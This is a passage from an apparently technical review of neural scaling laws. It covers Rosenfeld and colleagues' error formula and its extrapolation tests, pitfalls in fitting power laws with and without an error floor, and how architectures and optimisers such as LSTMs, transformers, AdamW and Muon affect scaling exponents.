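| WikiText-2 | 2 million words | AWD-LSTM | 1.01 | 0.22 | 3.9 |
| WikiText-103 | 100 million words | Transformer-XL | 0.74 | 0.56 | 3.2 |

Four of the fitted error floors are zero to many decimal places, probably because the measured errors were too far above the true floors for the fit to locate them. A network is unlikely to name every aircraft correctly, however many photographs it is trained on. The 19% floor for ImageNet applies to ResNets of one depth with one set of training settings, so it is not a limit on the task itself.

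The data exponents are far higher than those of Hestness and colleagues, who reported 0.309 for ImageNet top-1 error. Most of the difference arises because Rosenfeld and colleagues' exponents apply to only part of the error, as with the fixed-size translation networks. For a very large network, their fitted surface implies that the slope of the total error on log-log axes is about 0.37 at a sixteenth of ImageNet, 0.29 at a quarter and 0.15 at the full set. This range includes 0.309, but Hestness and colleagues drew a straight line, which has a constant slope. The fixed training settings may partly explain why the slope changes, since retuning had reduced similar bends in the 2017 curves.

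The text exponents should not be compared with those from a plain additive fit, because the envelope affects them too. On the three text collections, the fitted c is between 55% and 80% of η, so s never becomes small compared with η, and the envelope bends the surface everywhere rather than only near the guessing level. The shortcut that Rosenfeld and colleagues give for the irreducible error, g × c/η, is also inaccurate here. On Penn Treebank it gives 4.9, while the full formula gives 3.8.

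### Predicting larger networks

Cross-validation mostly tests a formula between the points it was fitted to. A harder test is to fit the formula to small networks trained on little data, then predict the error of large networks trained on a lot of data. Rosenfeld and colleagues did this on ImageNet, fitting only networks of at most 1/16 of the full size trained on at most 1/8 of the images. These made up 20 of the 49 combinations of network and data size, and none of the networks had more than 1.6 million parameters. The predictions for the larger combinations were off by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%.

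This is a good result given how much the error changes over the predicted range. According to the formula fitted to all the data, the error falls from about 56% at the top corner of the small-scale region to about 28% at full scale, where a 4.5% deviation is 1.3 percentage points. However, the mean deviation is nearly as large as the standard deviation, which suggests that most of the misses were in the same direction.

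On WikiText-103, the predictions were off by 0.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7%. The fitted loss falls from about 4.5 to 3.5 over the same span, so an average error of about 0.02 is small even relative to that drop. But the range of model sizes may be narrower than it looks. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe shrinking Transformer-XL by reducing only the inner dimension of its feed-forward layers. With the dimensions they list, those layers hold about 27.5 million of the 41 million parameters. If they left the other parameters unchanged, a network at "1/16 scale" would still have more than a third of the full model's parameters.

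Extrapolation worked poorly on textures, aircraft and human actions when the small-scale runs were too close to random guessing. A thirty-second of each of these datasets is only three or four images per class, far fewer than the 25 or so that the 2017 ImageNet networks needed. Near the guessing level, error barely changes with N or D, so the exponents are almost impossible to estimate from these measurements. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore warn that small-scale rankings of two designs mean little when error is near that level.

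The fit also needs at least two training set sizes, two model sizes, and as many combinations of them as there are constants to fit. More closely spaced small runs would help if there are too few points, but not if the data set is too small for a model to do better than guessing.

### Other ways to grow, and other networks

To test whether the formula holds for more than width, Rosenfeld and colleagues also varied the depth of their CIFAR10 networks by adding layers within each block. They fitted width scaling at several depths and depth scaling at several widths, and the formula fit both about equally well. They also checked it against published results for EfficientNet, a family of image networks that grows in width, depth and image resolution together. Those results come from varying only the model, so they do not test the data term.

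They compared the Wide ResNet on CIFAR100 with VGG, a plain stack of layers, and DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. They trained VGG and DenseNet each with both stochastic gradient descent and Adam. Across all five settings, the mean deviation stayed below 1% and the standard deviation below 6%. Each setting had its own fitted constants, so this shows that the same type of surface describes all five, but it does not show that they share exponents.

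Rosenfeld (2021), in the MIT doctoral thesis *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, concluded from the depth experiments that error depends on width and depth separately, not on the parameter count N as such. Two networks with the same N but different shapes can have different errors, so N is a convenient label for a position along a particular scaling policy. Anyone who changes the policy has to fit the constants again.

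### The cost of fixed hyperparameters

Keeping every hyperparameter fixed made the predictions possible, but it was also the main limitation. If the best learning rate depends on N, a rate that suits the standard network will make very small networks perform worse than they could, and the fitted exponent will reflect bad tuning as well as size. Rosenfeld and colleagues recognised this problem and conjectured that hyperparameters could follow their own scaling rules, and that errors measured under those rules would still fit their formula.

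Rules of this kind now exist for language models. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained transformers on a grid of learning rates and batch sizes and found that the best learning rate varies as

N^(−0.417) × D^(0.086)

when the batch size is also at its best. Over the 4,096-fold range of sizes that Rosenfeld and colleagues list for ImageNet, that would mean a 32-fold change in learning rate. Their image networks used a different architecture and training algorithm, so the figure only indicates how much a fixed setting could matter.

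The rules are not settled. An earlier instalment of *Predictable Scale* (2025) gave exponents of −0.713 for N and 0.307 for D, which would make the 32-fold change nearly 380-fold. When Ajroldi and colleagues tested their own rule on a 1.7-billion-parameter model left out of the fit, its predictions differed from the best learning rates on their grid by 37% on average. The best settings do follow approximate power laws, which supports the first half of the conjecture. But a policy that includes them needs more small runs to fit, and its errors add to those of the scaling formula.

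### What the thesis added

Rosenfeld's thesis extended the approach to pruning, which removes parameters from a trained network so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The procedure removes the 20% of weights closest to zero, resets the others to their values from early in training, retrains the network, and repeats. As more weights are removed, the error first stays near its original level, then rises as a power law, and finally levels off at a high value.

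The additive form described this poorly, because the curve leaves its low plateau in a different way. Rosenfeld used a new formula, which takes the error of the unpruned network as given. With five constants it fitted 4,301 pruned CIFAR10 networks with a standard deviation below 6%, when merely repeating a run with a different random seed already produced a standard deviation of 3.4%. Networks had nearly the same error whenever they had the same value of

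depth^φ × width^ψ × density

where density is the share of weights that remain, and φ and ψ are fitted constants. The parameter count of a ResNet is proportional to depth × width² × density, which is generally a different quantity. This supports the conclusion that the parameter count alone does not determine error. It also means that the smallest network for a target error comes from training a somewhat larger one and pruning it until its error has started to rise.

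Another chapter of the thesis examines where the power law comes from. It considers three possible sources of error on noiseless data: the network may be unable to represent the true function, the sample may be too small to determine that function, or training may fail to fit the sample. To remove the first source, Rosenfeld trained a small "teacher" network on part of CIFAR10 and used its outputs as the labels for other images. Larger "student" networks, the biggest with 64 times as many parameters, could represent the teacher exactly. The labels contained no noise because the teacher always gives the same output for the same image.

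The students' error still fell roughly as a power of D and then levelled off above zero. Students larger than the teacher could represent the true function, so an inability to represent it cannot explain either result for them. Rosenfeld attributed the power law to the limited sample and the plateau to a failure of training. The evidence for these two explanations is less direct, since it relies on elimination and comes from one data set. The students had the same network configurations as in the 2019 experiments, and if they also kept the same training settings, an unsuitable learning rate could have produced the plateau.

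The thesis ends with a conjecture about how to avoid the power law. In signal processing, a signal that contains no frequencies above some limit can be reconstructed exactly from regular samples taken at more than twice that limit (the Nyquist rate). Rosenfeld suggests that the functions behind natural tasks may be limited in a similar way. If they are, a learning algorithm that enforced the limit, a "Nyquist learner", could recover such a function completely from a finite training set and reach the lowest possible error. Rosenfeld does not provide such an algorithm.

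## How are the curves fitted, and how far do they extrapolate?

To fit a scaling curve, researchers choose a formula, decide which runs to include, and find the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured errors. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, reports that these choices can significantly change the conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to repeat the fit.

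There are several ways to measure how closely a curve fits the data. Many researchers minimise the squared difference between the logarithms of predicted and measured error, so a 1% miss counts equally at every scale. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, used a Huber loss, which squares small misses but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. This limits how far one failed run can shift the curve. They also started the search for the best constants from 40 different points and kept the best result, because a single search can get stuck on a poor set.

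Researchers usually leave a run out of the fit if it did little better than guessing or if training clearly went wrong. Barkeshli and colleagues found that in nearly all cases the fitted constants changed noticeably with the range of runs they included, and their reported confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty.

### Leaving out the constant

The most damaging choice is to fit a straight line on log-log axes when the loss has a floor. Suppose the true loss is

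loss = 1.5 + 2 × D^(−0.3)

where D could be in millions of tokens. Someone measures the loss at D = 1 and D = 100, gets 3.50 and 2.00, and draws a straight line through the two points. Its exponent is

ln(3.50/2.00) / ln(100) ≈ 0.12

which is well under half the true exponent of 0.3.

| D | True loss | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.63 | 1.15 |
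| 1,000,000 | 1.53 | 0.66 |

Within the measured range, the line is off by at most about 6%. But it crosses the floor of 1.5 at about D = 1,100, and at D = 1,000,000 it predicts a loss that no model could reach. The fitted exponent also depends on the range of D measured. A line through D = 100 and D = 10,000 has an exponent of only 0.045, although the underlying law is the same.

A third measurement would reveal the problem, because the true curve lies below the line between the first two and above it at larger D. In the 2017 Baidu experiments, the errors at the largest data sizes lay above the line. The team attributed this to poor tuning, but a missing constant could also partly explain it.

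Barkeshli and colleagues fitted loss against parameter count, with and without a constant, for six models from Pythia, a family of open language models trained on 300 billion tokens each. Omitting the constant nearly halved the exponent and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger. They warn that the exponent can easily come out too low by more than a factor of 2.

For this reason, exponents from fits with a constant should not be compared with exponents from fits without one. Kaplan and colleagues' data exponent of 0.095 came from a formula with no constant. Barkeshli and colleagues included a constant and obtained data exponents of 0.48 to 0.55 for small transformers trained on web text. These larger exponents are not enough to conclude that the second set of models learned far faster from data, because the formulas differ and the two studies differ in other ways too.

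Barkeshli and colleagues also checked whether a power law plus a constant was the right shape by comparing it with an exponential plus a constant, which has the same number of fitted parameters. The power law fit better in every comparison they report. They say its mean squared error on data curves was 50 to 100 times lower, though the averages they list range from about 6 times lower, for four-layer transformers on web text, to nearly 400 times lower, for text generated from word-pair frequencies. Even a factor of 6 is a clear difference, but an exponential is a weak alternative because it flattens very abruptly, and these errors were measured on the same points used to fit both formulas.

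### Estimating the floor

Including a constant removes the bias but makes the forecast sensitive to noise. In the example above, exact measurements at D = 1, 10 and 100 recover all three constants. If the middle measurement is 1% too high, the curve through the three points has a floor of 1.39, and its forecast for D = 1,000,000 is 1.44 instead of 1.53, about 6% too low. If the measurement is 1% too low, the forecast is 1.61, about 5% too high.

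Nearly all of this error comes from the estimate of the floor, the irreducible loss. Someone who already knew that the floor was 1.5 could use the same faulty measurements and still get within 0.001 of the true loss at D = 1,000,000, because the reducible part there is only 0.03. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that, in general, knowing the floor would reduce the problem to fitting a straight line. Even then, errors in the runs furthest from the centre of the fitted range would affect the forecast most.

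Real data can leave the floor poorly determined. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the fitted exponent of loss against compute varied from 0.048 to 0.074 depending on the limits set for the floor. A single power law with a floor of 1.042 did not fit a bend in the data. A sum of two power laws fitted the bend, but its floor was 0.106, about a tenth as high.

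Videau and colleagues kept the floor out of the fit by fitting differences in loss between pairs of runs. In each pair, one run had at least as large a model, at least as much data and a lower loss than the other. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the floor and leaves only the reducible part. After fitting the exponents, they estimated the floor from what remained. This cut the additive form's error at distant scales from 2.46% to 0.79% on one collection of runs and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another. Much of the additive form's extrapolation error therefore came from a badly estimated floor.

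Error bars should widen with distance from the fitted runs, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that uncertainty in the exponent alone makes them grow with the logarithm of that distance. In practice, they are often too narrow. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that standard confidence intervals contain the true loss less often than they should at larger scales, because they don't allow for the chosen formula being wrong.

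### One variable or two

A researcher with a grid of model sizes and data sizes can fit a separate curve of error against data size for each model size, or fit one surface to all the runs. Barkeshli and colleagues compared these options on 240 runs from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 experiments, known as Chinchilla after the resulting language model.

The surface used the additive form, with one data exponent for all model sizes, and was typically off by about 0.022 in loss. Separate curves, each with its own floor and exponent, were typically off by about 0.009. They were bound to fit better because they have many more constants. But their exponents mostly lay between 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.37 for the surface, which suggests that a single exponent is too rigid.

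Barkeshli and colleagues also tried regression with a small neural network that predicts the loss from N and D without assuming a formula. They fitted it to 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest, over 20 random splits. Its mean squared error on the test runs was almost half that of the additive form, and they recommend it instead.

That seems right for filling in gaps on the grid but is less convincing for forecasting, since a random fifth of the runs mostly lies between the others. Barkeshli and colleagues had to trim the edges of the range by hand because their fits were less accurate there, and a forecast for a larger model lies beyond the edge.

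The surface also needs a suitable grid. Many teams train every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, often about the ratio they plan to use in the final run. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why this is a bad design for a two-variable fit. If D = kN in every run, the additive form becomes

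loss = E + A × N^(−α) + B × k^(−β) × N^(−β)

where A and B are the coefficients of the model and data terms, α is now the parameter exponent and β the data exponent. The two exponents are often nearly equal in practice. When they are, the last two terms merge into a single power law with the coefficient A + B × k^(−β). The runs then determine that sum, but not A and B separately. The fit can still be good along the chosen ratio and useless for any other.

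Losses recorded partway through a training run can serve as extra data points, without the compute needed for more runs. Strictly, they belong to a training curve rather than a learning curve, because the learning rate at that point suits a longer run. But *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that including them greatly improves the fit.

### Judging a formula by larger runs

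Cortes et al. (1993) and Rosenfeld et al. (2019) checked their formulas against larger runs, but many other papers since 1993 have reported only the best-fitting constants.

The curve that best fits the measured points may not extrapolate best. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) trained an image transformer on up to 500 million examples, then measured its error on ImageNet after showing it ten labelled images per class. Power laws plus a constant fitted these points almost equally well with exponents anywhere from 0.24 to 0.40, though 0.24 fitted best. When they continued to between one and two billion examples, the curve with an exponent of 0.40 predicted the error best.

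They also proposed a new formula, for curves that have not fully left the guessing level:

(error − E) / (g − error)^κ = a × D^(−β)

Here g is the error of random guessing and κ is an extra constant. With κ = 0, the formula is the ordinary power law plus a constant. To test the new formula, the researchers simulated a classifier whose labels were wrong 20% of the time, so they knew the error floor was 20%. The ordinary formula recovered the right curve only when they discarded all the smaller training sets, while the new one worked with or without them.

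They then compared their formula with three older ones, including the pure power law and the power law plus a constant, on 72 image tasks and a smaller number of language tasks. They fitted each formula to the first half of a learning curve and used it to predict the second half. Their formula extrapolated more accurately than the other three. This was a fairly easy test, because the predictions extended to at most twice the data used for fitting.

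Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, entered a more flexible formula in the same contest. On log-log axes their curve consists of several nearly straight segments joined by smooth bends, or breaks. With one break it is

error = E + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

where x can be data, parameters or compute. Well below x = d, the last factor is close to 1 and the reducible error falls with exponent c₀. Well above d it falls with exponent c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the bend is. If c₁ is negative and large enough, the error rises after the break, which none of the earlier formulas allow. This can really happen: in double descent, the error gets worse for a while as scale increases and then improves again.

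The broken power law gave the best predictions on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' formula was now best on 14% of the image tasks and none of the language tasks. The gains were sometimes large. For one network learning to recognise birds, the broken power law's typical prediction error was about 2%, compared with 9% for a power law plus a constant.

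Each break adds three constants to the formula, and with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve, so the only evidence for it is its success in predicting points it was not fitted to. It has predicted such points successfully, but it cannot locate a break at a scale nobody has reached if the smaller runs show no sign of one.

### Curves that misbehave

All these formulas assume that the curve is at least smooth and fairly simple. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested this on learning curves for 28 learning methods and 265 data sets, all tables rather than images or text. They called a curve well-behaved if the error never rises with more data and each additional example reduces it less than the one before. They repeated each measurement 25 times and counted a violation only if it was statistically significant.

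On a curated set of 72 data sets, 14% of the curves were badly behaved. The previous version of the database, which had a quarter as many training set sizes, gave 8%. Up to 5% could be false alarms, so the older figure was barely above what chance alone could produce.

Most of the problem curves came from a few methods. The share of such curves was 1.5% for decision trees, 28% for small neural networks and 58% for one kind of support vector machine. In some, the error rose and then fell again, and in others it rose and did not come back down. Power laws fitted these curves badly, with a typical squared error more than ten times that for curves that only fell.

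It is unclear how much this matters for large networks. Putting the input features on a common scale largely removed the problem in the neural networks, and Yan and colleagues, unlike the 2017 study, did not tune any method to the size of the training set. But scaling studies of large networks measure only a few sizes, sometimes a factor of 2 or more apart, and could easily miss a bump between them.

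### The 2019 projections in hindsight

Hestness and colleagues made five projections in 2019, including the ones for ImageNet and word-level language models. They chose the targets by asking experts what accuracy would be desirable and by consulting earlier estimates of irreducible error.

| Task | Error in 2019 | Target | Data | Parameters | One pass on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 3.37 nats | 2.48 nats | 100 times | 23 times | 84 years |
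| Next character | 1.30 bits | 0.70 bits | 971 times | 456 times | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% | 12% | 750 times | 90 times | 44 years |
| Speech | 9.5% | 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times | 93 days |
| ImageNet | 19.4% | 5% | 81 times | 12 times | 84 days |

Nats and bits are units of cross-entropy, with natural and base-2 logarithms respectively.

The scale projected for word models is now ordinary. Hestness and colleagues projected a need for 23.8 billion parameters, 77 billion words and 84 years of processor time, or about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The largest model in Delphi, an open set of language models from 2026, has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens using 10²³ operations, about three times the projected compute.

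This doesn't show that the forecast was right about error. Delphi's developers used different test texts and measured loss on word fragments rather than words, so its loss can't be compared with the target of 2.48. The projection also omitted the irreducible loss, which matters a great deal when the target is so close to it. If the irreducible loss were 2.0 and the curve had the same slope at a loss of 3.37, reaching 2.48 would take about 640 times the data instead of 100. If it were 2.3, reaching the target would take about 5,300 times the data.

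The image projection has the same weakness. Rosenfeld and colleagues' fit for one family of ResNets levels off at 19% error, so on that curve no amount of data would bring the error down to 5%. The two forecasts differ so much that neither is much use for predicting error at such distant scales. The projected requirement was 103 million images, and Google already had 300 million in 2017. Those images were labeled with some 18,000 classes rather than ImageNet's 1,000, so they were not simply more ImageNet data.

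The hardware advice from Hestness and colleagues has held up worst. They expected recurrent networks to remain the standard for language and urged chip designers to provide more memory for them, but transformers soon replaced these networks. They had warned that changes in architecture are hard to predict.

### Forecasts of large runs

More recent forecasts have been narrower and much more accurate. The Marin project published its forecast for the largest Delphi model before training it. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the Delphi models, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and needed 300 times less compute than the training run.

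The design explains much of this success. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes a suite of 81 small runs at seven compute budgets for fitting, and seven larger runs for checking. A fixed recipe sets the model size, learning rate and other settings for any budget. It is much like Rosenfeld and colleagues' scaling policy, except that the learning rate changes with scale. The data mixture stays the same throughout. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a companion page on further training with mathematical text, uses a power law with a floor and states that a straight log-log line underestimates the loss at very large compute.

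Formulas differ in how accurately they predict the same runs. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several predictions for the seven large Delphi runs. The Marin team's own forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average, and the additive form in N and D missed by 0.149. The most accurate method missed by 0.009. It used TabPFN, a neural network trained to make predictions from small tables, to correct the additive form's errors. TabPFN alone missed by 0.053. Correcting the additive form with a method based on decision trees reduced its error only to 0.128.

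Flexible regression can therefore help beyond the fitted range, as Barkeshli and colleagues would hope, but here it worked best when used on top of a formula. These comparisons were made after the large runs had finished, whereas the Marin team committed to its forecast beforehand.

The additive form may have done poorly there because of how it was fitted. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a formula in model size and training tokens extrapolated well on particle physics data. The fit used the best result from several learning rates and random seeds for each of 136 combinations of compute budget and model size. The formula then predicted the loss of five later models, trained with up to 113 times the compute, with an average error of 0.26% and a worst error of 0.66%.

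Extrapolating a hundredfold or even three-hundredfold therefore seems possible when the data, architecture and tuning rules stay fixed. We can't infer much from this about forecasts where any of those three changes.

### Loss is not ability

A good loss forecast only partly predicts what a model will be able to do, which is what developers mostly want to know. Benchmark scores often stay near chance while the loss falls smoothly, then climb steeply. Marin Community reports that scores stayed near chance for Delphi models below about 10²¹ operations, where the probability of the right answer was already improving but the models still rarely chose it.

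When accuracy rises steeply as loss falls, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted accuracy. If accuracy rises from 25% to 75% while the loss falls by 0.1, a forecast that misses the loss by 0.02 misses the accuracy by about 10 points. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) found this sensitivity in a test of the Marin team's two-step method on Delphi. The second step, from loss to accuracy, fitted well, but small errors in the first step were enough to spoil the benchmark forecast.

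The link between loss and accuracy can also change. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that it depends on the training text, the text used to measure loss, and the task, and that in most cases it followed no predictable law. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports more success predicting accuracy directly from the training budget, without using loss. Its two-constant formula worked for models of up to 17 billion parameters, provided that the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed fixed.

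## Does a better architecture or optimiser change the exponent?

Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures and optimisers lower a learning curve but don't make it steeper. In the formula error = a × D^(−β), an improvement reduces a but doesn't change β. Later work mostly supports this claim about the data exponent. The clearest exception is that transformers seem to gain more from extra training compute than LSTMs do.

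The difference matters a lot for forecasts. Suppose a standard method has a data exponent of 0.10. One new method lowers the error by 5% at every training set size D. Another starts with the same error as the standard method but has an exponent of 0.12.

To match the first method, which has 5% lower error at every D, the standard method needs (1/0.95)^(1/0.10), or about 1.7, times as much data. The second method has an exponent of 0.12 instead of 0.10. When its data grows by a factor of g, the standard method's data must grow by a factor of g^(0.12/0.10) = g^1.2 to keep up, which is g^0.2 times the second method's growth.

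| Growth in data | Extra data needed to match the lower curve | Extra data needed to match the steeper curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 times | None |
| 10 times | 1.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.7 times | 4 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.7 times | 16 times |

Whether the exponent changes also affects how researchers choose between architectures. Hestness and colleagues suggested comparing architectures on small data sets, because more data should reduce every architecture's error by the same proportion. If the exponents differ, the architecture with the lowest error on a small data set may not have the lowest error on a large one.

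### The original comparisons

The 2017 claim relies mainly on three pairs of curves. The two word-model architectures had exponents of 0.066 and 0.070, the two speech models had 0.299 and 0.296, and the character models trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam had 0.0936 and 0.0954.

These pairs rule out large differences in slope but not small ones. The gap was widest for the word models, but over their 400-fold range of data it would change the ratio of the two losses by only 2.4%. Uneven tuning could easily hide or create a change of that size. But if the gap is real, after a millionfold increase in data for both models, the LSTM would need a further 2.3-fold increase to restore the original ratio. All three comparisons used recurrent networks, so they provide little evidence about more radical changes of architecture.

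The character models show why it matters which exponent you compare. Their error falls so slowly with more data that SGD would need about 1.7 times as much to make up for Adam's 5% advantage. But Adam's best networks were also 8 to 11 times larger, so needing less data did not mean needing less compute.

If one pass through the data costs an amount proportional to N × D, the model-growth exponents of 0.92 and 0.78 make the cost grow as D^1.92 with Adam and D^1.78 with SGD. Dividing each data exponent by the matching power gives the compute exponent, which says how fast the loss falls as compute grows:

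Adam: 0.0954 / 1.92 ≈ 0.050

SGD: 0.0936 / 1.78 ≈ 0.053

Adam has a slightly higher data exponent and a slightly lower compute exponent. Both differences are too small to mean much, but they show that a result about one exponent doesn't automatically apply to another.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Changing a transformer's shape mostly moves the loss curve up or down rather than changing its exponent. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and the same number of parameters. With their parameter exponent of 0.076, closing a 3% gap takes about 1.5 times as many parameters. Networks of different depths followed nearly the same curve of loss against parameter count, apart from those with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions. This held only when the count excluded the embedding parameters, which turn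 tokens into vectors.

For translation, Bansal and colleagues compared their standard transformer with a transformer-LSTM hybrid and with a transformer that had only a decoder, the part that generates text. The data exponents barely changed. They concluded that more data can make up for a slightly worse architecture, as Hestness and colleagues would have predicted.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, found that architecture affected the data exponent. They trained Wide ResNets of several widths and depths on different amounts of CIFAR-10 data. The exponent rose with width up to a point and then stopped changing, while depth had a milder effect.

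This is weaker evidence against the 2017 claim than it looks, because each network stayed the same size as the data grew, and the narrow ones may have been running out of capacity. But Bahri and colleagues also report that networks that learn their features scale noticeably better than models with fixed random features. They suggest that architecture designers could aim for a larger exponent.

The strongest evidence that architecture can change the exponent comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They trained LSTMs and transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters on web text and recorded the lowest loss each family reached at each compute budget. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the remainder. One type of transformer used the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate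 schedule of early transformers.

| Network | Compute exponent |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |
| Older-style transformer | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. According to the fitted exponents, the LSTM's disadvantage grows about sixfold with each hundredfold increase in the modern transformer's compute, while the older-style transformer's disadvantage grows only about 1.2-fold. The move from LSTMs to transformers therefore seems to have made the curve steeper, while the many small improvements to transformers since 2017 seem mostly to have lowered it.

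Gundlach and colleagues used this to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The improvements they tested directly gave less than a tenfold gain at small scale. When they extended the curves to 2023 compute budgets and added estimates from other studies, they found a total gain of about 3,360 times, most of it from replacing LSTMs.

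That total is very uncertain because the fits begin at 10^16 operations and the largest models used only about 2 × 10^17, while the 2023 budget is 1.3 × 10^22. If the loss at 10^16 operations is held fixed, changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because its training passed the error signal back through 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could use a window of 128. Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on how to scale LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might change the slope. But they cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol that also found steeper scaling for transformers.

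Even if the gap is real, it doesn't refute Hestness and colleagues, because a compute exponent reflects how well a network uses both data and parameters. An LSTM would still have a lower compute exponent than a transformer if it gained as much from extra data but less from extra parameters. None of these studies separated the two effects for LSTMs.

Gains that grow with compute would matter for predictions about AI systems that automate AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, a sudden improvement in algorithms would not raise capabilities very far until developers had more compute.

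### Muon and AdamW

Most language-model developers have used AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay. Muon is a newer optimiser that adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that no single direction dominates the update. It usually reaches a given loss with less data or compute than AdamW, and several groups have asked whether that advantage grows or shrinks with scale.

Direct comparisons of optimisers suggest that the compute exponent stays about the same. Gundlach and colleagues found little difference in slope between SGD and AdamW, although their SGD runs were less stable. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, Muon, and a version of Muon that controls the size and direction of each weight matrix separately. They trained mixture-of-experts models, which send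 each token through only some of their parameters, and found compute exponents of about 0.05 for all three optimisers. AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss, and 2.01 times as much as the modified version.

The evidence is less clear when researchers fit data and parameter exponents separately. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) fitted the additive form for each optimiser. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan et al., 2026) did the same with models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

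| Study | Optimiser | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | AdamW | 0.156 | 0.280 | 1.73 |
| Wen and colleagues | Muon | 0.186 | 0.207 | 1.81 |
| Volkova and colleagues | AdamW | 0.49 | 0.38 | 2.11 |
| Volkova and colleagues | Muon | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.90 |

Muon has the smaller data exponent in both studies, which would make its advantage shrink as the training set grows. But the studies disagree about which optimiser has the larger parameter exponent and which has the higher irreducible loss. The irreducible loss should depend on the text rather than the optimiser, so a difference there suggests that the fits are compensating for errors elsewhere.

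Wen and colleagues' formulas predict a slightly higher loss for Muon (2.573) than for AdamW (2.571) at 7 billion parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter. This prediction is weak because the difference of 0.002 is smaller than the typical error of either fit, which was 0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon. In the same study, Muon's measured speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times in small models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, which is better evidence that its advantage shrinks as models grow.

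Volkova and colleagues tested how stable their separate fits were by leaving out one run at a time. The coefficients and exponents shifted together by large amounts, while the predicted losses hardly changed. They therefore tried a formula in which all optimisers share AdamW's exponents:

loss = E + A × (ρ_N × N)^(−α) + B × (ρ_D × D)^(−β)

α is the parameter exponent and β is the data exponent. Each optimiser has only two constants of its own, ρ_N and ρ_D. An optimiser with a ρ_D of 2 gets as much out of each token as AdamW gets from two. For Muon, ρ_D was 2.08 in one family of models and 1.41 in another, while ρ_N stayed close to 1.

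When they fitted both versions to models below a billion parameters and predicted the loss at 1.5 billion, the shared exponents gave less than half the prediction error of the separate ones. The shared exponents fit the measured runs less closely, with an error for Muon at least six times that of the separate fit. The curves may therefore differ somewhat in shape, but estimating the exponents separately for each optimiser currently makes forecasts worse. A saving in data also doesn't always bring an equal saving in time. SOAP, a more complex optimiser, had a ρ_D of 2.57 in the first family, but its advantage fell to 1.44 when they measured running time instead of tokens.

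Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that the optimiser changes the parameter exponent. They studied a simple model with a fixed, random hidden layer, training only the output weights. On data with statistics chosen to resemble those of language, the parameter exponent was 0.12 for plain gradient descent, 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 for a stand-in for Muon. In their explanation, gradient descent learns the directions in which the data vary most and neglects the others, while optimisers that learn all directions at more similar speeds make better use of each added parameter.

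However, gradient descent ran for 2,000 steps at every model size, with a step size set by a fixed rule. Larger models may have been further from converging when training stopped, which would flatten the curve. Ramani and Jain deny that the effect is only due to slower convergence, but an experiment with a fixed number of steps can't easily test this. They leave open whether the effect carries over to large language models.

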